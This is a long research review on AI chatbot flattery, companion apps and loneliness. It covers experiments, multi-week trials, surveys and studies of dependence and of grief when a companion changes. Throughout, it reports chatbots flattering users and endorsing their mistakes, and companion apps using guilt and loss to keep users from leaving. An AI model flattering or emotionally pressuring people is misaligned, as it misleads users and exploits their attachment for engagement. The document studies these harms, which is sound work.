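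A person with no wish to be flattered could make the same choice. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure she was in the right in a quarrel. She consults an adviser and thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right nine times in ten, or a useless one, who tosses a coin. If he agrees with her, she should raise the chance that he is a good judge to 60%. If he disagrees, she should lower it to 34%. Ruth would therefore rate an adviser who agreed with her higher and go back to him, even if she didn't care about praise. This makes preference for a flatterer poor evidence of motivated belief unless the person knows they are being flattered.

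Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and spent far more of their time following useless advice. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought asking uninformed questions had led to the worse result with the agreeable chatbot.

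The students wanted working programs and had no obvious reason to wish their mistaken ideas were true. This is good evidence that subtle flattery can mislead people who have no motive to be misled, as long as they lack the knowledge to check it. The experiment also suggests that knowing chatbots can be overly agreeable is a weak defence. Half of the students described such chatbots from their own experience, but most still did not notice the one in the experiment. However, the experiment was small, and the correcting chatbot was given a list of the student's misconceptions, which an ordinary chatbot would not have.

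Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 young adults pairs of replies, one of which contained some form of manipulation, and asked whether anything felt manipulative. Almost everyone (31 of 34) spotted simulated intimacy and the promotion of particular brands, but only 17 spotted excessive flattery. Even fewer would probably notice it in ordinary use, because the question put participants on alert and they could compare the flattering reply with a plain one. People who thought they understood AI well did no better.

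#### What people do when they notice

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) describes an experiment in which the flattery was too crude to miss. A hundred people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used the standard ChatGPT and half used a version that agreed with whatever answer they suggested. Participants had to use their chatbot for the first question but could ignore it afterwards. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the flattery group.

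The count of 29 may overstate how many people trusted the flatterer. It repeated each person's own guess, so anyone who consulted it and then ignored it would still seem to have followed its advice. Carro looked more closely at 16 people who used the flatterer throughout and never learned the correct answers. All but one said it was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them. One participant was happier with it and said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

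Carro concludes that people distrust a flatterer even when they can't check its answers. The evidence for this is mixed, because the fall in trust was statistically significant only among participants who saw the correct answers. Carro also rejected 70 of the 170 submissions, some of them because the chatbot had failed to flatter.

Sun and Wang found that a chatbot's tone affects whether people become suspicious when it adapts to their opinion. When the chatbot paid compliments, people rated it less authentic if it adapted to their opinion (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it gave both sides (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they rated it more authentic if it adapted (4.09, compared with 3.71). In written comments, 26 participants who used the complimentary, adapting chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, adapting version noticed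 that it agreed with him but attributed this to the quality of his arguments.

The theory of motivated belief would predict his explanation, because he noticed evidence of flattery and explained it in a way that flattered him. His explanation could also be an honest inference, since good arguments sometimes win agreement. He would have to see whether the chatbot also agreed with someone who held the opposite view.

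Other people recognise flattery and like it anyway. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites older experiments in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they knew the praise was insincere. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant in one of the recent studies who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Two students in the programming experiment said that a friendly tone encouraged them, while another would have preferred a rude chatbot.

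The stakes may explain much of this variation. People who noticed the flattery lost nothing by discounting it when the question was which month Napoleon died in, but someone asking about a quarrel with a sister has a good deal at stake. The experiments also differ in how obvious the flattery was and how easily people could check the facts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wanting to believe the chatbot. A better experiment would use equally obvious flattery on a question that matters to the participant and one that doesn't, and test whether people tolerate it more on the first.

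People can also enjoy praise without believing it. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed people's views. A user could therefore return for praise she sees through and still be misled by the facts that come with it. Both accounts would then be partly right, since the wish would bring her back and the deception would change her mind.

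### Pressure to stay, and machines that pass as people

A chatbot can also keep someone talking without pleasing them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly two in five with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. The researchers then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people engaged up to 14 times as much when the chatbot used the most effective tactic as when it gave a neutral farewell.

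The multiple is so large partly because someone who has said goodbye normally says little or nothing more. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. They also felt more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. Romance fraudsters use guilt in a similar way, but their victims usually have a relationship of weeks or months to protect. These participants had only just met the chatbot, and the pressure still worked for a while. People can evidently stay in a conversation longer than they meant to without holding any false belief about it.

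A chatbot used for fraud would also pass as a person. The most direct test is a week-long texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which 22 volunteers trusted a language model more than a human partner and complied with more of its requests. The volunteers believed both partners were human, which probably helped the model, because people in the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues trusted the same reply more when they thought a person had written it. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain because Gressel's sample was so small.

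The label did not significantly change how much the reply shifted people's judgement of the quarrel. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but flattery affected them about as much as it did the others. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

### Whether some people are easier to flatter

Research on fraud suggests that traits such as loneliness and idealisation might make people more susceptible to flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of flattery varied with age, sex, race, attitudes to AI, use of AI and five broad personality traits. Hardly any of these made a difference, though in the first experiment flattery had a somewhat greater effect on the judgement of people who liked AI. No trait significantly changed how much more people trusted or preferred the flattering chatbot.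 The researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

That may be true, but it goes a little beyond the evidence. The experiments measured personality with ten questions, two for each trait, which could easily miss a real difference. Detecting that flattery works better on some people also takes a much larger sample than detecting that it works at all. Most importantly, the experiments did not measure loneliness or attachment style (how anxious or distant someone tends to be in close relationships), so they neither support nor contradict the idea that lonely people are more at risk.

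In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. A reputation for objectivity may make flattery more persuasive. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so some could also have called the source objective because they had accepted its verdict in their favour.

There is little evidence on prior beliefs. In the experiment on self-driving cars, people who started with the most extreme opinions changed least, though someone already at the top of a scale can't move any higher. Experience with chatbots may offer some protection. Among the 24 programming students, those who used chatbots more often seemed to suffer less from the flattery, but they were no better at noticing it.

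### Minutes and months

Long-con fraud works because trust and investment accumulate. In a fifteen-minute experiment, "Daniel" would have been charming and asked Carol for nothing. No participant in these experiments had spent six months confiding in the chatbot, so none had that investment to lose. The experiments can show that flattery shifts a belief, but in a delusional spiral each shift makes the next one easier, and that could only appear over many conversations.

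Researchers can't work out the long-term effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation. If every conversation added 2.68 percentage points to the extremity of a person's views, a hundred conversations would put them past the end of the scale. The effect must level off or fade at some point, and a single session can't show when. It might even reverse. Bo and colleagues point out that 15 minutes is not long enough to learn a chatbot's habits, so users might come to recognise its flattery after a few weeks. They might instead come to depend on it.

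Real users also choose their chatbots. Participants in an experiment all have to finish the conversation, but a user who finds a chatbot cloying can delete it on the first evening. A larger share of those who remain after six months will be people who like being agreed with, so the average effect in an experiment may understate the effect on long-term users. For the same reason, participants' wish to use the chatbot again, reported straight after the conversation, is a poor guide to how many would come back.

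Finally, Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing anyone. Participants could ring a friend that evening and hear the other side. Someone who has stopped speaking to the friend, partly on a chatbot's advice, no longer has that check, and no ethics committee would let researchers cause such a break to study it.

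## Trials of chatbot companionship lasting weeks

Since 2025, researchers have run several trials in which people talked to a chatbot almost every day for two to five weeks. Most of these trials measured loneliness and emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that its absence causes distress or other relationships suffer. Few measured false beliefs, so the trials are better evidence on why people stay with a chatbot than on how it misleads them.

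### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. The conversations produced more than 300,000 messages.

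In the revised version of the paper, neither the mode nor the kind of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic (compulsive and harmful) use. The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came out in March 2025 and reported that people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. It also reported that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Of these effects, only a possible reduction in dependence after personal conversations remains in the revision, and its statistical significance is borderline.

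Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the revised result doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In the first version, Fang and colleagues reported that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but without a group that used no chatbot, they could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Participants also talked to the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, barely more than the minimum, and most had never used a companion app. Their use was quite different from that of someone who confides in a chatbot for an hour every night.

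### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

People who chose to use the chatbot more were consistently lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and they saw less of other people, whatever mode or topic they had been given. This finding appears in both versions and is easy to misread.

The researchers assigned the mode and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Lonely people may talk for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for what happened afterwards. A man whose wife leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and have talked to the chatbot more, even if the talking did him good. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang warned against concluding that more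 use necessarily has bad consequences.

The trial provides a weak test of whether spending more time with a chatbot causes harm. People given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. The voice was assigned at random, so loneliness can't explain the extra time. If the extra minutes did harm, the voice group should have ended up worse off, but it wasn't significantly so. However, two minutes a day may be too little to matter, and a friendly voice might have benefits that offset any harm.

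Longer studies can at least show which came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to a summary by Hedrih (2026), loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using them seemed to leave people lonelier later. Folk told 404 Media that he was reluctant to call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and statistical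 corrections can't fully make up for that loss.

To settle the question, researchers have to assign the use itself at random, as Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a study in France. They asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they nevertheless found the conversations pleasant and that the study had 12,365 participants.

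This is the best evidence so far that using a chatbot for companionship can cause loneliness, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's replies caused it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik suggested in their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that a daily conversation about personal matters might encourage people to brood. If so, writing about the same worries in a diary might have had the same effect, but the trial had no diary group to test this. The harm may also have been slight, because the planned sample was large enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice.

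Flattery might have contributed too. According to the plan, a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel could strengthen the user's grievance and discourage them from making up, as it did in the short experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't say how often this happened.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people face to face. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness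 was 0.16 standard deviations.

These people had mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that after giving up AI they had begun asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Chatbot use may therefore increase loneliness even among people who don't treat the chatbot as a friend, because they stop asking other people for small favours. The evidence is limited because participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it.

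Zhao and colleagues also found that the heaviest users gained no more from stopping than light users did. This counts against the simplest reading of the MIT trial, that each extra minute a day makes people lonelier. People who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. That would make sense if a chatbot displaces human contact gradually, through habits that form over months, but the result comes from people who mainly used it for work.

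### Why some trials find relief

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In another of their studies, the relief recurred over a week of use.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues tested something similar for two weeks and got a different result. They randomly divided 296 first-term students into three groups, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. One group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be the ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, and texting Sam worked no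 better than keeping the journal.

The quality of Sam's replies doesn't explain this. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party, and a third of the students in the human pairs swapped contact details at the end.

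Much of the conflict with De Freitas and colleagues comes from when loneliness was measured. They asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation, while Li's team compared loneliness before the first day with loneliness after the last. Sam also improved students' mood straight after they talked to it. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely every evening for two weeks and still leave them as lonely at the end as they were at the start.

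The human partners differed too. Strangers who talk only once get nothing from each other beyond that conversation. Li's students had met their partners briefly in person and could expect to see them around the university, so the study compared Sam with the beginnings of a friendship.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they rated their social lives.

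| Trial | Length | Comparison | When loneliness was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One conversation to a week | Another person, videos | Around each conversation | Companion relieved loneliness |
| Li and colleagues (UBC Psychology) | Two weeks | A fellow student, a journal | Before the trial and at the end | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | Weekly | No significant difference |
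| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Life as usual | Before the trial and at the end | Lonelier with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Throughout, and two weeks later | Less lonely without AI |

Researchers found that loneliness eased only when they asked about it around the time of a conversation. The longer trials found anything from no effect to slight harm, and their sample sizes may explain the difference. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had 155 people finish, so it would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which is several times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore compatible with that of the French trial.

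The result is also compatible with a small benefit, and some people may benefit more than the average. Most of the students in Li's trial were not very lonely at the start and had many chances to meet people. The researchers say that a companion might do more for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined.

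### Wanting more and liking less

If chatbots don't make people less lonely in the long run, it is odd that people keep using them for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested one possible reason in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Research on addiction distinguishes liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may badly want the next bet and hardly enjoy it.

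To test this, the researchers varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's calculations as it writes. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, with jokes, professed feelings and interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions of the model this way and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

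At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People also felt less and less understood over the month.

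At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. But the classification divides people into four groups by whether each of the two went up or down, so random changes alone would put about a quarter of them in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional rather than political, it was about one more for every 11. The first result is only just statistically significant, and only because the researchers tested for an increase rather than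 a change in either direction.

Neither the warm nor the cold versions affected loneliness, depression or general well-being after a month. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm. The French trial did find harm, and its comparison is stronger because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to talk for a month or only once.

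These results could explain why people stay even without a false belief. Judy, the fraud victim who felt "completely addicted" to her nightly conversations, would have found them hard to give up even if she had doubted everything she was told. The results also show a problem with training chatbots on ratings collected after one conversation. Warmth is most appealing then, so the ratings overstate how much people will enjoy it a month later. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

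### Who became dependent

Fang and colleagues report that in the MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it were more dependent on it and used it more compulsively. Victims of romance fraud are also more trusting than other people, though a trusting nature is different from trust in a chatbot. Trust in a chatbot can grow out of dependence, because someone who turns to it with every worry has a reason to think well of its advice.

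Loneliness at the start is a less certain warning sign. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined data from the same trial with records of how people use ChatGPT, and linked starting loneliness to worse outcomes. Much of that link may mean that lonely people stayed lonely, because in the first version of the MIT paper, starting loneliness predicted loneliness four weeks later almost point for point. Signs of dependence were more common among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth.

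Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 people who were lonely, anxious or otherwise vulnerable with 47 who were not. The vulnerable group was no more likely to say that Replika had affected their relationships, though a difference could easily be missed in groups this small. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. In the University of British Columbia trial, few students kept talking to Sam. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial with 149 people in which those who talked to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

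These results suggest that an ordinary adult is unlikely to become dependent on a chatbot within a month. As in the short experiments, though, participants had not chosen the chatbot for themselves, and most had no particular need for it. The results therefore do not show that chatbots are harmless to people who seek them out or feel a need for them.

### Belief in a mind behind the chatbot

Two of the trials measured whether people believed the chatbot had feelings or awareness. Guingrich and Graziano asked people on the first day, before they knew which task they would get, how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. The more they wanted it, the more of a human mind they later attributed to Replika. The correlation was 0.40, which is fairly strong for a study of this kind. The correlation with loneliness was almost zero.

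This is close to what the theory of motivated belief predicts, since the wish for company came before the belief. Some participants also attributed a mind to the word games, but wanting company didn't predict that, so the people who wanted it weren't just agreeing with every odd statement in a questionnaire. Those who saw Replika as more human also said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends. Their scores on a standard scale of social health showed no such pattern, so they may have imagined some of the benefit.

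However, the wish for company was not randomly assigned, and people who have it may differ in other ways. Guingrich and Graziano still found it among the best predictors when they tested 29 characteristics, but in the more conservative of their two models its contribution was small compared with that of people's general attitudes to AI.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth rather than users' wishes. When asked after a month how conscious AI seemed to them, people who had used a warm version gave ratings 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had used a cold one. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general really are conscious, although most still thought they weren't. A single conversation had no such effect on that belief. The warmth was not evidence of consciousness, because the researchers had raised and lowered it in the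 same model.

Users were assigned the warm versions at random, so their wishes can't explain this difference. A chatbot's manner can therefore shift a belief over several weeks even when users have no unusual need for company. Nobody has yet combined the two designs to test whether a warm chatbot persuades people who long for company more than it does others.

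## Surveys and interviews of people who use AI companions

Participants in the trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. People who choose a companion for themselves and keep it for months are closer to Carol's position. Researchers have studied them mostly through surveys, interviews and forum posts. But people who want a companion already differ from people who don't, so it is hard to tell how the companion affected them.

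### Users who did not come for company

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a paper by Stanford University researchers in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. All of them had used the app for more than a month, and half for more than a year. About 60% were in a romantic relationship, so the lack of a partner can't explain why most of them used it.

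Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, rather than entertainment, curiosity or practical help. But when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as friend or partner. The questions explain at least part of this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that many users had become attached without admitting it. The first question allowed only one answer, so someone who talked to a character mainly for fun and also thought of it as a friend would count only under entertainment. The researchers used a language model to sort the free descriptions, and it could place the same description under several headings.

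Some users seem to drift into companionship. *Living with AI Companions*, which followed Character.AI users for about a year, found that those who used the app more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more, after adjusting for their earlier levels of both. Among the 331 who were still using it, the share whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 52% to 66%. Very few called the chatbot a romantic partner (3.3% at first and 3.6% later). By contrast, everyone Whitty interviewed about romance fraud was hoping for a partner before the offender first wrote to them.

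### Companionship and well-being

The Stanford study measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about satisfaction with life, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored about half a point lower than others who used them as intensively, on a scale where the average was between 4 and 5. The gap between single people and people with partners was almost exactly the same size.

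Stanford (2026) announced that opening up to chatbots about personal issues had made some people feel worse, but the survey can't show this because it questioned people only once. The conversations suggest that much of the distress came before users confided in chatbots. In chat histories donated by 237 participants (464,687 messages), 61% of the conversations in which users revealed most about themselves involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled that foster parents had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Someone with such a history would probably score low on well-being whether or not they had told a chatbot about it. Participants chose which conversations to share, so these percentages may not be typical.

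The researchers report that companionship had a stronger link with low well-being among intensive users. Their coefficients show that more intensive use went with higher well-being among people who used the app mainly for other reasons, but had almost no link with well-being among those who used it mainly for companionship. Heavy companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones, but they lacked the advantage that other heavy users had. This pattern appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using the app, which left about 130 in the companionship group.

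Having few close friends and relatives did not strengthen the link between companionship and low well-being either. The link between intensity of use and well-being did vary with the number of close contacts, and the researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. But in the same data, heavy users generally reported higher well-being than light users, and the difference was largest among people with the fewest close contacts. Chatbots may help isolated people a little. Another possible explanation is that the intensity questionnaire asks about emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent, and enthusiastic people may answer both those questions and the well-being questions more positively.

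### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team led from Aalto University in Finland, sought stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing what people wrote before and after they started using an AI companion. They found Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" and collected all their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first contribution to a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these people with users of similar habits and language who posted about other chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about no AI. Software trained on posts from mental-health forums then estimated how often each person wrote in a lonely, depressed or suicidal way.

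The paper reports that lonely language increased by 63% to 106% relative to the comparison groups. Nearly all of that effect comes from a fall in the comparison groups. The paper's detailed results show that lonely language rose by only 0.03 on its measure among Replika users, and fell by between 0.30 and 0.47 in all three comparison groups. Companions might have prevented a similar improvement in their users. But the fall could also have come from the matching, if it selected comparison users who were having an unusually lonely year and then returned to normal. The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because suicidal language rose slightly among Replika users while falling in the other groups.

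Another problem is that the study uses a person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, not their first conversation with Replika, and something must have prompted that post. The posts used to identify users begin in January 2023. In February, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play, and many distressed users turned to the forums. The study therefore can't separate the effects of having a companion from the effects of losing one. The people it followed also went on to post in a community where loneliness is a common subject, which alone could have changed their language.

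### How reliance grew

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps, and fitted their accounts to an established model of how human relationships develop. In the first stage, people tried a companion because they were curious, because friends used one, or because nobody else was available. Many did so during a lonely period. But Hedrih reports that in Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, people did not use chatbots more after a breakup.

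In the second stage, users gave the companion a name or a personality and began to rely on it. One man who had lost his partner chose a celebrity character that reminded him of her, because both were always positive. A romance fraudster has to build a profile that matches the victim's hopes, but this man knowingly chose the match himself.

By the third stage, the companion had become part of daily life and users feared losing it. One woman said she no longer saw a need for friends because Replika was enough for her. She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. Another participant's family complained about how much he used chatbots.

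Some of the effects on other relationships were good. One man prepared for a difficult conversation with a friend by practising on a character who resembled her, and said that it helped him order his thoughts. Another took his companion into online arguments, where they worked as "a team" against everyone else. This use is less reassuring because the companion was inclined to agree with him.

The stages resemble the grooming that Whitty's interviewees described, but nobody was steering these users towards a payment. The evidence for the sequence is thin. Yuan and colleagues interviewed each person only once and recruited them from companion communities, which are unlikely to include people who tried an app and got bored. The model they borrowed has five further stages in which relationships deteriorate and end, but the interviews contain almost nothing about those.

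### What users have put in

A person who has spent a year naming, shaping and confiding in an AI companion has a simple reason to stay with it. It has stored a year of conversations about her sister, her job and her bad knee, and she would lose the use of them if she switched to a new one. The sunk-cost effect might also help to explain why she stays, but it applies only if her past effort keeps her there beyond what the companion is now worth to her.

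*Living with AI Companions* provides a rough test of whether past investment keeps people using a companion app. About a quarter of the people who answered its second survey had stopped using Character.AI. If past investment kept people there, those who had used the app longest or were most willing to confide in it should have been the most likely to stay. Neither factor made a significant difference, nor did using the app mainly for companionship. Intensity of use did make a significant difference, and a person one standard deviation above average on that measure had nearly twice the odds of still using the app.

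This is some evidence against sunk cost and for current habit. The test would miss a modest effect, though, and the survey asked how willing people were to confide in the chatbot, not how much they had told it. Intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the people who had invested most may be missing. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that points in a similar direction, finding that the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

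Companies evidently think reminding users of their investment keeps them from leaving. According to Neuroscience News, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared" and their memories. The message presents leaving as destroying something the user helped make. It doesn't require users to believe anything false about the chatbot, though "we" suggests that the chatbot loved them too.

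### When the company changes the companion

People's reactions to losing a companion suggest how much they valued it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, the app kept working and users kept their companions' names and faces, but many felt that a different character was now answering. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a study of one forum in which users expressed grief, anger and distress. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) used the same event to test whether a company's decision could cause mourning and worsen users' mental health, and found signs of both. A sudden change like this is better evidence than an ordinary survey because the company imposed it on everyone at once, so users' existing unhappiness can't have caused it.

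*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users also grieve after a companion's personality changes, so the reaction does not depend on losing the companion altogether.

Users of general assistants have reacted similarly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it to paying subscribers within days because so many users protested. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many wanted the old model's manner back, although they had lost no stored photographs or erotic feature and could use a more capable model in the same app.

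This evidence doesn't show how common such feelings are. Users who hardly noticed the change had no reason to post about it, and thousands of protesters can be a tiny fraction of a service's hundreds of millions of users. Protest also isn't a reliable measure of investment, because a user may protest over the year she has put in or because she will miss future conversations.

### Whether grief shows a false belief

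Grief for a chatbot doesn't prove that the user mistook it for a person. People grieve for a childhood home when it is demolished, without believing that the house loved them. Grief shows that someone valued what they lost, and people can value a routine, a source of comfort or a particular way of talking, even though none of these has a mind.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) found in interviews that users of companions felt emotions as strong as those in a relationship with a person, but did not treat the chatbot as fully conscious. Similarly, the fraud victim Paul missed a "girlfriend" he no longer believed was real.

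What users grieve about reveals more about their beliefs than how much they grieve. Suppose two users lose the same companion. One says her evenings are empty. The other says the company has locked his companion away and she must be frightened. The first user is accurately describing her own loss. The second is grieving for the chatbot, which makes sense only if he thinks it can suffer, and there is little evidence that it can. Researchers could ask users what they are grieving about, but counting sad forum posts would not distinguish between these two users.

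A user may know that her companion is software and still believe that it understands her better than anyone else does. If she loses it, her grief would look the same whether she was right, wrong or had never considered the question. If she was wrong, losing it wouldn't correct her, because she would learn only that a company controlled it. She may conclude that the company took away someone who understood her, and her belief would then be stronger.

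### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether to call these bonds attachment or behavioural addiction. In psychology, attachment is a lasting bond with a particular figure, usually a parent or partner, whom a person turns to when distressed, relies on for the confidence to face the world, and misses badly when separated. Behavioural addiction is usually defined by symptoms that include craving, needing ever more of the activity, distress without it, and returning to it after trying to stop.

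Julian De Freitas, who has led several studies of companion apps, thinks attachment theory already explains people's relationships with the apps, according to the HBS AI Institute. Others prefer to explain these relationships as addiction. Neuroscience News describes a study that matched users' reports to the standard symptoms of addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. The study distinguished users absorbed in fantasy role-play, users attached to the chatbot as a friend or lover, and users who could not stop asking questions.

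Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers agreed that people form personally meaningful connections with them, but found that the studies fell short of showing either true attachment or a distinct addiction. They prefer to describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Some users could still be attached or addicted in the full sense, since the reviewers' conclusion is about the strength of the evidence.

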